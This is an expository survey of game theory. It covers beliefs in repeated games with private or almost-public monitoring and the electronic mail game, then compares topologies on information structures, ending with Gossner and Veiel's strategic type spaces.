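*Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2002) studies repeated games in which each player sees only a private signal of what the others did. *Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2012) takes up one of its examples. In each period, two partners each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each then has a good outcome (G) or a bad one (B). Neither sees the other's action or outcome.

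The outcomes depend on an underlying result that nobody observes. It is good with probability 0.9 if both partners cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner's outcome differs from this result with probability ε = 0.025, independently of the other's. A good outcome adds 1 to a partner's payoff, and cooperating subtracts 0.4. Cooperating raises her chance of a good outcome by at most 0.35, so she would always defect if she cared only about the current period.

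Suppose both partners follow tit-for-tat, which here means cooperating in the first period, then cooperating after a good outcome and defecting after a bad one. After one period, each partner has one of two private histories, (C, G) or (C, B). These histories are the partners' types, and the table gives their joint distribution.

| | Partner 2 had a good outcome | Partner 2 had a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
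| Partner 1 had a good outcome | 0.856 | 0.024 |
| Partner 1 had a bad outcome | 0.024 | 0.096 |

The top left entry is 0.9 × 0.975² + 0.1 × 0.025². Applying Bayes' rule again means dividing each row by its total. A partner assigns probability 0.972 to the other having had a good outcome if their own was good, and 0.203 if it was bad. Higher-order beliefs follow as in the example with two signals.

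The same calculation works at any later date. Let θ be a payoff state that may also affect the signals, with known initial probabilities μ₀(θ). Let σᵢ(a | h) be the probability that player i takes action a after private history h, and let P be the known distribution of the signals given the actions and the state. Then the probability of a state and a pair of histories of length t is

μ(θ, h₁, h₂) = μ₀(θ) × Πₛ σ₁(a₁ˢ | h₁ˢ) · σ₂(a₂ˢ | h₂ˢ) · P(y₁ˢ, y₂ˢ | a₁ˢ, a₂ˢ, θ),

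where the product runs over the periods s = 1, …, t. The actions and signals of period s are aᵢˢ and yᵢˢ, and hᵢˢ is player i's history before that period. This distribution is a common prior for the game from date t + 1 onwards. Dividing by the total probability of h₁ gives player 1's belief about the state and player 2's history. If there are finitely many states, actions and signals, the type space is finite and the analyst has nothing to approximate.

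The formula needs care when a player departs from her own strategy. Suppose partner 1 defects in the first period, although tit-for-tat calls for cooperation. Her history then has probability zero under μ, so conditioning on it would mean dividing zero by zero. Phelan and Skrzypacz note that a player's beliefs do not depend on her own strategy. The factors σ₁ are the same for every history partner 2 might have, so they cancel and she can leave them out. If she defected and had a bad outcome, she gives probability 0.054 to his having had a good one, instead of 0.203, because her defection made a bad underlying result more likely.

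Partner 2 cannot detect the defection, because a bad outcome is possible whatever she does, so he keeps the belief that tit-for-tat and his own outcome imply. Phelan and Skrzypacz assume full support, meaning that every combination of signals has positive probability after every combination of actions. Bayes' rule then determines each player's beliefs about the others' histories even after her own deviations. Without this assumption, a player might see a signal that was supposed to be impossible, and the analyst would have to specify what she believes next.

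### Histories as a correlation device

In a repeated game with public signals, everyone has the same history, so the players can treat the rest of the game as a fresh start. They cannot do this with private signals, because they enter the second period with different but related information. Phelan and Skrzypacz describe continuation play as a correlated equilibrium, in which a device draws a recommendation for each player from a joint distribution, each player sees only her own, and nobody gains by ignoring hers. The private histories serve as the device. Phelan and Skrzypacz cite Michihiro Kandori's observation that this device becomes increasingly complex as the game goes on.

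In the partnership game, past outcomes do not affect future payoffs, so there is only one payoff state from the second period onwards. All private histories then have the same belief hierarchy, so they are redundant types, like the heads and tails types in the investment game with a coin toss. But tit-for-tat depends on these histories, since a partner who has just had a bad outcome defects because she expects the other to defect too. Replacing the histories with their hierarchies in the universal type space T* would remove the information that the players use to coordinate.

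### The electronic mail game with one message

When the payoff state is unknown, private histories can also have different hierarchies. In the electronic mail game, for example, each player's type is the number of messages her computer has sent. In Morris and Shin's simpler system, player 1 sends a single message and player 2 never replies, so each player has only two types. The table gives the types' joint distribution if the state is bad with probability α and the message gets lost with probability α.

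| Player 1's history | Player 2's history | θ | Probability | With α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the bad state | No message | 0 | α | 0.10 |
| Saw the good state | No message | 1 | (1 − α)α | 0.09 |
| Saw the good state | Message | 1 | (1 − α)² | 0.81 |

The earlier example showed that both players can invest under this system when α is 0.01. For any α, if player 2 invests whenever he receives the message, player 1's expected payoff in the good state is

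(1 − α) × 1 + α × (−2) = 1 − 3α

if she invests. With α = 0.1, this is 0.7. Without a message, player 2 gives the good state probability (1 − α)/(2 − α), which is below 1/2, and stays out. It is therefore an equilibrium for player 1 to invest in the good state and for player 2 to invest when the message arrives, as long as 1 − 3α ≥ 0, which means that α is at most 1/3.

In the uncapped game, a player 1 whose computer has sent one message and received no reply cannot invest, although she too knows that the state is good. A reply should have come, so its absence raises the probability she gives to her message having been lost from α = 0.1 to 0.526. That probability stays at 0.1 when no reply can come, because the absence of a reply is then no evidence about the message.

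Suppose instead that the computers can send at most N messages in total. The last message has no confirmation, so its sender believes with probability 1 − α that it arrived, and the argument above applies to her and to the player who receives it. For all earlier types, Invest is eliminated as in the uncapped game. Both players therefore invest only if the state is good and all N messages arrive, which has probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁺¹. With α = 0.1, this probability is 0.81 for one message, about 0.31 for ten and less than 0.005 for fifty.

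The type space is finite for every N, and the analyst knows it exactly as long as N is part of the rules. If the true exchange has no limit, a model with a cap is an approximation. It correctly gives the smallest loss from investing for every type except the two that send and receive the last message. Raising the cap therefore eventually corrects the model for any particular type, in line with the density theorem. But a model with a cap of one predicts that the players usually invest, when they never do.

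### What the method does not avoid

With two actions and two signals, a player has 4ᵗ conceivable histories after t periods, which is 256 after four periods and 1,048,576 after ten. A table of the joint distribution for two players after ten periods would need about 10¹² entries. If the players never randomise and never deviate, each can work out her past actions from her past signals, so she has only 2ᵗ histories. After ten periods, that is 1,024 histories per player and about a million joint entries.

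If the game has no last period, each date still has a finite type space, but there are infinitely many dates to analyze. Phelan and Skrzypacz point out that even for tit-for-tat in the partnership game, a direct check would require calculating a player's beliefs after infinitely many histories and confirming after each one that she wants to follow the strategy.

The method also depends on knowing the signal technology. Suppose the partners do not know whether ε is 0.025 or 0.04 but agree that the two values are equally likely. The analyst can include ε in the state θ, and the histories still serve as types. If partner 1 privately learned something about ε before the game, her type must include that information as well as her history. If the analyst does not know what the partners initially believed about ε, or about each other's beliefs, the rules no longer determine the type space, and the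 analyst has to choose an initial one, as in a one-shot game.

Some equilibria make this choice less important. *Common Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2019) studies players who learn about an unknown state of the world from noisy private signals. For almost all signal distributions, it constructs equilibria in which the state eventually becomes approximately common knowledge. These are ex-post equilibria, meaning that each player's strategy would still be a best reply if she learned the state, so her initial beliefs about it do not matter. *We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known* (Yamamoto, 2017) obtains a similar result for a hidden state that keeps changing. Players in this model see only a noisy public signal of the state and always remain uncertain about how their signals work.

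The strategies must be known too. The histories serve as the same labels under any strategies, but their probabilities depend on σ₁ and σ₂. If partner 2 might be following grim trigger (cooperating until the first bad outcome and then defecting forever) instead of tit-for-tat, the same history has different implications for what he will do next. Equilibrium analysis assumes each player knows the others' strategies, so an analyst can test one proposed equilibrium with one sequence of type spaces. To search through all possible strategies, she would have to calculate new beliefs for each candidate.

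Planning for teams raises the same difficulty. In *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004) replaced the planning problem of a team with partial observations, such as a group of robots, with a series of smaller Bayesian games. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) state explicitly in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that an agent's types at each stage are its histories of actions and observations. The probabilities of these histories come from the initial state and the team's plan for the earlier stages. The agents receive the whole plan, computed in advance, so it is reasonable to assume that they know each other's strategies.

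Oliehoek and colleagues proved that solving these Bayesian games from the first stage to the last gives an optimal plan if the payoffs correctly include the value of future play. But the best future plan depends on which histories are likely, and that depends on the earlier plan. One therefore cannot compute the values by working backwards from the last stage alone, as one can for a single agent. Their exact method has to consider all possible past plans and is feasible only for very small problems.

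### Beliefs about states instead of histories

Many strategies use only part of a player's history. Tit-for-tat, for example, depends only on the latest outcome. It can be described with two private states, "reward", in which the player cooperates, and "punish", in which she defects. A good outcome moves her to reward and a bad one moves her to punish. More generally, a finite-state strategy has a finite set of private states, an action or a random choice of action for each state, an initial state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the player's latest action and signal.

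According to Phelan and Skrzypacz, Mailath and Morris were the first to point out how much finite-state strategies simplify the players' beliefs. If partner 2 follows such a strategy, his current state determines how he will play. Partner 1's own history then matters to her only because she can use it to infer that state. After ten periods, she can replace her belief about his million possible histories with a single number m, the probability that he is in the reward state. She updates m by Bayes' rule after each period. For example, if she cooperates and the outcome is bad, m falls from 1 to 0.203, as in the table above.

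The number of private states does not grow over time, but m can still take infinitely many values. Phelan and Skrzypacz therefore work with ranges of beliefs. They start with a range for each of a partner's private states, apply Bayes' rule for every action and signal, and repeat until the ranges stop changing. For tit-for-tat with ε = 0.025, a partner in the reward state always ends up with m between 0.923 and 0.972, and a partner in the punish state with m between 0.036 and 0.189. Her expected payoffs are linear in m, so if she wants to follow the strategy at both ends of a range, she also wants to follow it everywhere in between. Checking the four endpoint beliefs is therefore enough to cover infinitely many histories.

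With a discount factor of 0.9, tit-for-tat passes this check. The check assumes that the partners' initial states follow the distribution that tit-for-tat produces in the long run, as if they had already played for a long time. Both partners start in the reward state with probability 0.659, both start in the punish state with probability 0.264, and otherwise they start in different states. Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that if any random start supports a finite-state strategy as an equilibrium, such a long-run start does too. If ε rises to 0.04, the ranges widen, and tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for any start.

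Precise knowledge of the other player's state can even prevent cooperation. Suppose ε is 0.025 again and the cost of cooperating falls from 0.4 to 0.357. If both partners are certain to start in the reward state, a partner who has a bad first outcome believes with probability 0.203 that the other is still in that state. This probability is slightly too high for her to be willing to defect, as tit-for-tat requires her to do in punishment. If a random draw sets the initial states and each partner begins only 96.4 per cent sure that the other is in the reward state, a bad outcome lowers her belief to 0.185. She is then willing to punish, and tit-for-tat is an equilibrium again.

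When the other player's strategy has finitely many states, a player's problem is like that of a single decision-maker who acts on noisy signals of a hidden state. Such problems are called partially observable Markov decision processes, and Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues report that methods for them can identify equilibria in finite-state strategies.

*Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020) simplifies beliefs in another way. In its model, the players don't know a fixed fact V. In every period, each player sees a private noisy signal of V, and everyone sees all the actions. A player would like to summarise her signals by her belief about V. But if the others do the same, she also has to predict their beliefs, which seems to bring back the infinite hierarchy.

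They show that the chain stops at the second step, because the signals are independent of each other once V is given. Player i's signals then tell her about player j's belief only through what they tell her about V. If ξᵢ(v) is the probability she gives to V = v, the probability she gives to player j having the belief ξⱼ is

Σᵥ ξᵢ(v) · πⱼ(ξⱼ | v),

where πⱼ(ξⱼ | v) is the probability that j holds this belief when V = v. Everyone can compute πⱼ from the public actions and the players' strategies. The example with two signals from the investment game has the same structure, and for a high type the formula gives the familiar 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

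A player's belief about V, together with the public distributions, thus determines all her higher-order beliefs. This would not hold if the same disturbance could affect two players' signals, because one player's signal could then be informative about the other's in a way that her belief about V did not capture.

### When signals are almost public

An analyst can know a type space exactly and still want to replace it with a simpler one. The most tempting simplification is to assume that signals are public, because all players then have the same history and don't need to form beliefs about each other's histories. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, asked whether equilibria of the game with public signals survive when the signals are slightly private.

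The model starts from a game with a public signal y and lets each player see a private signal instead, which she can interpret as a value of y. The private game is ε-close to the public one if their payoffs are within ε of each other and two conditions hold for every value of y and all actions. First, the probability that everyone's signal indicates y is within ε of the probability of y in the public game. Second, a player whose own signal indicates y gives probability at least 1 − ε to everyone else's signal indicating it too. The second condition makes the event that everyone's signal indicates y (1 − ε)-evident in Monderer and Samet's sense, so after a single period the players have something close to common knowledge of the signal. Over many periods, however, small differences can become important.

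Mailath and Morris found that the outcome depends on how much of the past the strategies use. A strategy has bounded recall if the player's action depends only on the date and the last L signals, for some fixed L. Suppose the strategies in an equilibrium of the public game have bounded recall, and the equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player would lose by deviating. Then the same strategies, applied to the private signals, are an equilibrium of every private game close enough to the public one. A player only needs to be confident about how the others interpreted their last L signals, and a small enough ε ensures this whatever happened earlier.

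"Close enough" can mean extremely close, as in a pricing example by Phelan and Skrzypacz. Two firms with no production costs secretly set prices and observe only their own numbers of customers. There are normally five customers in total, so a firm that sells to none or to all five knows that the other has also seen an extreme result. Each firm charges the high price of 4 if it had between one and four customers in each of the last two periods, and otherwise charges zero. These price wars are an equilibrium when the total is always five. But if each customer chooses the cheaper firm with probability 0.9, the price wars remain an equilibrium only if the probability that the total differs from five is below 4 in 10 million. With a production cost of 1 per customer, price wars of one period are enough to deter undercutting. These shorter wars remain an equilibrium when that probability is as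 high as 0.04, given a suitable random start and customers who choose the cheaper firm 95 per cent of the time.

Strategies that remember early signals forever can fail no matter how close the games are. Mailath and Morris illustrate this with grim trigger in a prisoners' dilemma. Both players exert effort until a low signal arrives and then shirk forever. Suppose a high signal has probability 0.9 if both exert effort, 0.6 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. With public signals, grim trigger is then a strict equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

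Now suppose the signals are slightly private and player 1 sees a low signal in the first period. She starts to shirk and is almost sure that player 2 does too, giving odds of, say, 1 to 1,000 that he saw a high signal and is still exerting effort. A high signal is twice as likely if he exerts effort as if he shirks, so each one she sees after that roughly doubles the odds. After ten high signals the odds are about even, and after twenty she is almost certain that he is still exerting effort. She would now do better to exert effort too, but grim trigger requires her to shirk, so it is not an equilibrium of the private game. Making the signals more nearly public lowers the initial odds, but a longer run of high signals can still reverse them.

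The example depends on a high signal being more likely when one player exerts effort than when neither does. If it were less likely, high signals would confirm that player 2 was shirking, and grim trigger would still work with only two private signals. But grim trigger can fail if player 1 can distinguish two kinds of high signal, one of which still indicates effort.

The general theorem requires two conditions. The first is that the strategies are separating. This means that along some endless sequence of signals, a player who starts in one private state never reaches the same state as a player who starts in another, and the two keep choosing different actions from time to time. The second is that some player's private signals are rich, meaning that whatever the others are doing, she could see a run of signals that points towards it, even if all the signals in the run indicate the same public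 value. If the strategies in a strict equilibrium of the public game are separating and have finitely many states, they are not an equilibrium of any sufficiently close game with rich signals. (The private signals must also be able to disagree in every possible way.)

The two theorems together cover most finite-state strategies. Mailath and Morris found one that neither has bounded recall nor is separating, and it also fails when signals become private.

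These failures occur only after very unlikely histories. Twenty high signals in a row while both players shirk have a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. A player therefore gains very little on average by abandoning grim trigger, although she may gain a lot after a particular history. The same was true in the electronic mail game, where only one unlikely type would abandon the plan. Mailath and Morris considered whether they could repair the strategy by changing it only after the problematic histories. They concluded that such a change seems to require further changes elsewhere, until the strategy no longer resembles the original.

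Mailath and Morris's negative result does not rule out cooperation with private signals, because it concerns only strict equilibria. Other researchers have constructed belief-free equilibria, in which players randomise so that each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the others' histories. The players therefore do not need to work out each other's types. But an indifferent player must randomise differently after histories that leave her with the same payoffs, which Mailath and Morris consider arguably implausible.

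## Comparing whole information structures under a common prior, 1996–2024

The 2006 distance compares players who already know their types, but a modeller often has to choose between two complete models before anyone has learned anything. She then compares information structures, which are common-prior models that give the joint probability of payoff states and types. The natural test is whether two structures lead to similar equilibrium outcomes overall, and very unlikely types hardly affect the result.

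For example, suppose the separate case of common knowledge in the electronic mail game has probability δ = 0.99. Type t₁₂ still never invests and is as far from t₁∞ in the 2006 distance as before. Yet the players have an equilibrium in which they invest with probability 0.99, almost as often as if someone announced the state publicly. If δ = 0, nobody ever invests. A useful measure of closeness must be unaffected by the unlikely types when δ = 0.99 and reflect the failure of coordination when δ = 0.

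### Fixed states or fixed labels

Monderer and Samet proposed a measure of how close two information structures are in 1996. They fixed a set of states of the world and one probability distribution over it, and varied what each player can observe. In the electronic mail game, for example, a state records how many messages arrived. Under one information structure, each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent, and under another, both see only the payoff state. Roughly, two structures are close if the players very likely have approximate common knowledge (common p-belief with p near 1) that each player's information is nearly the same under both. Monderer and Samet showed that this is the minimal topology that gives the continuity of equilibrium they required.

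In a 1997 paper published in 1998, Kajii and Morris fixed a countable set of type labels for each player and varied the probabilities. For instance, two values of α in the electronic mail game give two structures with the same labels. For two structures to be close, the players need approximate common knowledge that the beliefs attached to their labels are close. Bergemann and colleagues report that the exact relation between the two topologies remained unknown until 2023, when Kambhampati proved the results equivalent.

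Both approaches let payoffs depend on the players' types in any way, so a game could make investing dominant for t₁₂ alone. This simplifies the proofs. But neither approach ties a type to its belief hierarchy, and Bergemann and colleagues think this makes the topologies hard to interpret.

### Closeness in games of pure conflict

Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2022), in *Value-based distance between information structures*, consider only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have several equilibria, but they all give player 1 the same expected payoff, called the value. The distance between two structures u and v is the largest possible difference in value,

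d(u, v) = sup |val(u, g) − val(v, g)|,

over all finite zero-sum games g with payoffs between −1 and 1. It is therefore a tight bound on what a player could gain or lose if one structure replaced the other.

They found a way to compute it without searching through games. A garbling replaces a player's signal with a random signal that depends only on the original one, so it can only destroy information. Let q₁u be the structure u after a garbling of player 1's signal, and vq₂ the structure v after a garbling of player 2's. Then

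sup (val(v, g) − val(u, g)) = min ‖q₁u − vq₂‖,

where the minimum is over all pairs of garblings and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences in probability. One half of the proof is short. In a zero-sum game, garbling player 1's signal cannot help her and garbling player 2's cannot hurt her, so val(v) − val(u) is at most val(vq₂) − val(q₁u). With payoffs between −1 and 1, that difference is at most the sum of the differences in probability. The distance d(u, v) is the larger of this number and the corresponding number with the players' roles exchanged.

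We can use the formula to compare a public announcement of the state with the electronic mail game, leaving out the separate case of common knowledge. Player 1 cannot be worse off in the electronic mail game, because she still knows the state and player 2 knows less. Player 2 can act as if the state were good exactly when he has received a message. He is wrong only if the state is good and the first message is lost, which happens with probability α(1 − α). The distance is therefore at most 2α(1 − α), or about 0.02 if α is 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as messages become reliable.

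In this respect the value-based distance is the opposite of the strategic topologies on types. In *Value-Based Distance Between the Information Structures* (2019), an earlier version of the article, Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault give the intuition that players can benefit from common knowledge only if their interests are partly aligned, as in a coordination game. A sequence of countable structures converges to a countable structure in this distance exactly when the associated belief hierarchies converge in the product topology.

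Finite structures also give good approximations here. Suppose half of all messages in the electronic mail game get lost. The probability that ten or more arrive is 1/2,048, so deleting those cases and rescaling the remaining probabilities changes the value of any zero-sum game by at most 0.001. The resulting structure has only six types per player. The same truncation works for any countable structure, because the types outside a large enough finite set have little total probability. In the uniform strategic topology, by contrast, every finite type is at least a fixed distance from the types in the electronic mail game.

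The number of types needed has no upper limit, however. Gensbittel and colleagues constructed an infinite sequence of structures in which any two are at least some fixed ε > 0 apart. They start from a random sequence whose first element is correlated with the state and whose later elements each depend on the one before. In the nth structure, player 1 observes the first n odd-numbered elements and player 2 the first n even-numbered ones. All structures from the nth onwards have the same nth-order beliefs, and each gives both players one more signal than the last, yet the values do not converge uniformly across all games, as they would with a single decision-maker.

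So no finite list of structures comes within ε/2 of all the others. No fixed number of types per player is enough for every degree of accuracy either, because finitely many structures of a given size approximate all structures of that size. The result also gave a negative answer to the last of three problems that Mertens posed in 1986. A positive answer would have helped to prove that values converge in long repeated games.

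### An equilibrium concept that depends only on hierarchies

Bergemann and colleagues returned to general games in 2024. They define an information structure as a probability distribution over payoff states and belief hierarchies, with a fixed prior over the states. This definition excludes redundant types, which can matter in a Bayesian equilibrium because they let players coordinate. They therefore use the belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium, which allows this coordination without redundant types.

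In this equilibrium, a mediator who knows the state and everyone's hierarchy recommends an action to each player. The recommendations must satisfy two conditions:

- Obedience: no type can gain by choosing a different action from the one recommended to her.
- Belief invariance: given a player's hierarchy, the probability of each recommendation to her does not depend on the state or on the other players' hierarchies.

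In the earlier game with two coins, the mediator can recommend A or B to each player with equal probability, giving both the same letter if θ = 1 and different letters if θ = 0. A player learns nothing about θ from her own recommendation, but both players earn 1 for certain. The concept thus gives the same outcomes whether or not the model includes the coins.

ICR also allows such correlation, but under ICR each player can hold her own theory of it, whereas here the mediator's rule is common to all players. Betting in the earlier game is therefore impossible in equilibrium, although ICR allows it. These equilibria always exist, unlike Bayesian equilibria in measurable strategies.

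An outcome is the joint distribution of actions and states. For a given game, two structures are strategically close if every equilibrium outcome under one is within ε of an outcome under the other in which almost no type could gain more than ε by changing her action. Because this limit applies to each type separately, the plan that t₁₂ would abandon in the electronic mail game does not qualify.

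### The almost common knowledge topology

Two structures may have no hierarchy in common even if they are very similar. If one gives players private signals that are right with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.91, every type differs at the first order. Bergemann and colleagues therefore compare neighbourhoods. For structures P and P′, let O(ε) be the set of combinations of state and hierarchies that lie within ε of the support of P and also within ε of the support of P′, measured in the product topology. Let C(ε) be the event that O(ε) is common (1 − ε)-belief. The distance is

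d_ACK(P, P′) = inf {ε ≥ 0 : P(C(ε)) ≥ 1 − ε and P′(C(ε)) ≥ 1 − ε}.

In words, the players must, with high probability under both structures, have approximate common knowledge that their hierarchies are close to hierarchies in both structures. The table below compares two message systems with a public announcement of the state, for α = 0.01.

| Message system | Value-based distance from announcement | d_ACK from announcement | Highest probability that both invest |
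|---|---|---|---|
| One message, no reply | at most 0.02 | about 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited confirmations | at most 0.02 | about 0.5 | 0 |

With unlimited confirmations, many types have hierarchies that are close in the product topology to common knowledge of the good state. But the good state is not approximate common knowledge, because it never becomes common 2/3-belief.

Read literally, the formula is too lenient because it ignores how likely each hierarchy is. Suppose a public signal leads both players to assign probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to the good state. These beliefs occur with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 under one structure, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 under another. The hierarchies are identical, so the formula gives a distance of zero. But in the investment game the players can invest with probability 0.4 under the first structure and only 0.1 under the second. Bergemann and colleagues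 observe that when all players have the same information, the topology should reduce to weak convergence of the distribution of their beliefs, which separates these two structures. The definition must therefore also require that similar hierarchies have similar probabilities.

Their main theorem states that this is the coarsest topology in which equilibrium outcomes are continuous in every finite game. Convergence in this topology ensures that outcomes converge, and any topology with that property is at least as fine.

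The proof that close structures have similar outcomes starts from an equilibrium under P and extends its recommendations to nearby hierarchies by averaging. Under P′, it then requires players to follow these recommendations wherever closeness is approximate common knowledge, as in Monderer and Samet's 1989 proof.

The other direction requires a game that separates any two structures that are not close. In a 2023 presentation, Bergemann and colleagues explain that payoffs may depend only on actions and θ, so the game cannot directly make an action dominant for particular types. This rules out simply making one action dominant for types under P that resemble nothing under P′ and letting it spread to other types, as in the electronic mail game. Their game also has players report their beliefs up to some finite order, using the scoring rules from 2006. A player whose report reveals one of these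 types then has a strict incentive to choose the action, and it spreads from there.

Bergemann and colleagues also prove that two structures are close in this topology exactly when, with high probability, the players' hierarchies are close in the 2006 strategic topology. This characterization requires no separate condition about common knowledge, because the strategic topology already restricts beliefs at arbitrarily high orders.

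### Why simple structures are enough

A structure is simple if each player has finitely many types, each with a different first-order belief. Bergemann and colleagues prove that simple structures are dense in their topology. A later version of the paper is a chapter of Veiel's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Information Economics* (2025). It keeps the definition and the main theorem but splits the density proof into two steps, first for finite structures and then for simple ones.

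The first step divides the hierarchies into small cells in the product topology and adds up the prior within them:

P′(θ, c₁, c₂) = the probability under P that the state is θ and the players' types are in cells c₁ and c₂.

The 1985 and 2006 proofs gave each cell the beliefs of a single representative, which could leave the new types without a common prior. Here each new type has the average belief of the types in its cell, so P′ is a common prior.

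Averaging can change behaviour, as in the earlier model of the electronic mail game with five types. Suppose α is 0.1 again and all types of a player who have received at least 25 messages are merged. These types agree on at least their first 50 orders of belief. The merged types can invest together, although none of the original types could. But the outcome hardly changes, because the probability that either player is a merged type is only about 0.005, and all types with fewer messages still stay out. The cells have to suit the structure, because if α were 0.001, the same merged types would have a probability of about 0.95 and the error would be serious.

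The second step separates types with the same first-order belief by giving them very weak private signals about the state. No signal can change the belief of a type that is certain of the state, as most types in the electronic mail game are, so one first has to mix in a tiny probability of the other state. Types that all gave the good state probability 1 might then give it 0.9999, 0.9998 and so on. These differences barely affect payoffs but serve as labels for the rest of the hierarchy.

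Dekel and colleagues warned in 2006 that assuming first-order beliefs determine the whole hierarchy is a strong restriction. It remains one for a model of fixed size, but Veiel points out that information structures that satisfy this assumption can approximate all equilibrium outcomes in all finite games if the number of types may grow.

The same device can replace the mediator. In the game with two coins, players who see heads can hold slightly different beliefs about θ from players who see tails, which makes the coin tosses part of their belief hierarchies. Bergemann and colleagues show that every belief-invariant equilibrium outcome is close to the outcome of an approximate Bayesian equilibrium in a nearby simple structure. This requires at least two payoff states, because beliefs about θ cannot differ if it has only one possible value.

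### Why this does not contradict the 2006 result

Dekel and colleagues showed that finite types with a common prior are not dense in the strategic topology, using an example of two traders who openly disagree about the state. No common prior can produce those beliefs, so these traders appear in none of the information structures that the 2024 theorem covers, and the theorem can hold without their beliefs being approximated.

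Density in the 2006 sense requires a finite type close to each individual type, whereas the 2024 theorem requires only that, with high probability, the types that occur are close to types in the original structure. The merged types in the electronic mail game may therefore be poor approximations, provided they are rare.

Some sequences of common-prior structures do not converge to a common-prior structure. As α falls to zero in the electronic mail game, every type except the first has beliefs that approach an even split between her two neighbours in the list. In the limit, every row of the prior would have to be equally likely, which is impossible with infinitely many rows. Bergemann and colleagues therefore extend their topology to "improper" priors, whose total mass may be infinite, and show that every sequence whose members get ever closer to each other then has a limit.

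### Choosing what players know

In information design, a designer chooses the players' information structure to influence what they do. If she can also choose which equilibrium they play, earlier theory shows that finite structures are enough, because she can recommend actions. The problem is harder when she is cautious and expects the equilibrium that is worst for her.

Suppose she wants both players to invest. The state is θ = 1 with probability 0.4 and θ = 2 with probability 0.6. When θ = 2, investing earns 1 whatever the other player does. If she tells the players nothing, both may stay out, because a lone investor's expected payoff is 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2. If she announces the state, both may stay out when θ = 1. The following structure does better.

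| θ | Player 1's type | Player 2's type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |

Player 1's type 1 knows that θ = 2 and invests. Player 2's type 1 gives this case probability 0.60/0.87, or about 0.69, so he expects at least 0.69 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.07 from investing and invests. Player 1's type 2 gives probability 0.27/0.40 = 0.675 to facing player 2's type 1, so she expects at least 0.025 from investing and also invests. Player 2's type 2 is certain that he faces player 1's type 2, so he invests as well. Investing is the only rationalizable action for every type, and the structure is simple.

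A cautious designer often has no best structure, because she can always do slightly better with another. Bergemann and colleagues prove that she can still get as close as she likes to the upper limit of her achievable payoffs with simple structures. Their theorem covers any designer whose payoff depends continuously on the set of equilibrium outcomes, and it assumes that every combination of actions is a strict equilibrium in some payoff state. The example does not meet this assumption, but it can be checked directly.

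The theorem does not give the number of types needed. Someone may also have to choose an information structure before knowing the game, as when a bank buys software to analyse financial data. Gensbittel and colleagues conclude from their own result that no finite menu of structures contains a good substitute for every structure such a buyer might want, even if the buyer will only face zero-sum games.

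## An exact finite description of types for one fixed game, 2025–2026

The universal type space keeps every difference between types that could matter in some game, but an analyst who studies only one finite game can discard most of these differences. In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Gossner and Veiel work out which ones she has to keep, with no approximation error.

They replace each type with its reduced type, the sequence of sets of actions that survive each round of ICR for that type, starting with all the player's actions in round 0.

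In the investment game, Not survives every round. Invest survives round m + 1 exactly when the player gives probability at least 2/3 to the event that the state is good and the other player still has Invest after round m. Once Invest has dropped out, it cannot return. A reduced type therefore either has both actions until Invest drops out in some round r = 1, 2, 3, …, and has only Not from then on, or has both actions forever. The table classifies some familiar types of player 1.

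| Type of player 1 | Round in which Invest drops out |
|---|---|
| Low type, private signals (80 or 90 per cent accurate) | 1 |
| t₁₁ | 1 |
| High type, private signals (80 per cent accurate) | 2 |
| t₁ₖ, for k = 2, 3, 4, … | 2k − 2 |
| High type, private signals (90 per cent accurate) | never |
| High type, shared signal (90 per cent accurate) | never |
| t₁∞ | never |

The high type with 80 per cent accuracy has the same reduced type as t₁₂, although t₁₂ knows that the state is good and the high type has doubts. The email types t₁₂, t₁₃, t₁₄ and so on each have a different reduced type. The 2006 construction, which labelled types by their smallest ε's, put these email types in one group when the investment game was the only game on the grid.

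### The smallest sufficient description

A reduced description must be self-contained, meaning that a player's belief about the state and the others' reduced types determines her own reduced type. Gossner and Veiel call such a description a type space quotient. It has a set of reduced types for each player and a map that assigns one of them to every possible belief of this kind. It must be possible to translate every ordinary type space into these reduced types.

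Different beliefs can lead to the same reduced type. Suppose a player assigns probability 0.5 to the state being good and the other player keeping Invest forever, 0.3 to the state being good and the other player losing Invest in round 4, and 0.2 to the state being bad. Her probability that the state is good and the other player still has Invest is 0.8 until round 4 and 0.5 from then on, so she loses Invest in round 5. If the three probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, this probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and she again loses Invest in round 5.

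Being self-contained is not enough, because a description with one reduced type per player is self-contained in every game but contains no information about behaviour. Frames are also special cases of quotients, and one of them sorts types by whether they can invest in the end. But if two players are both certain that the state is good and that the other cannot invest, then "cannot invest" is a consistent label for each of them, even though elimination would never remove Invest for either. Sequences rule this out, because a player who is certain that the state is good and that the other loses Invest in round r loses it herself in round r + 1, and two players cannot each lose it one round later than the other.

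Gossner and Veiel therefore also require each reduced type to determine which actions survive every finite round. The universal type space meets this requirement but is far larger than necessary. They prove that there is a unique smallest description that meets it, which they call the strategic type space, and that its members are exactly the ICR sequences. Merging types that have the same sequence turns any other adequate description into this one.

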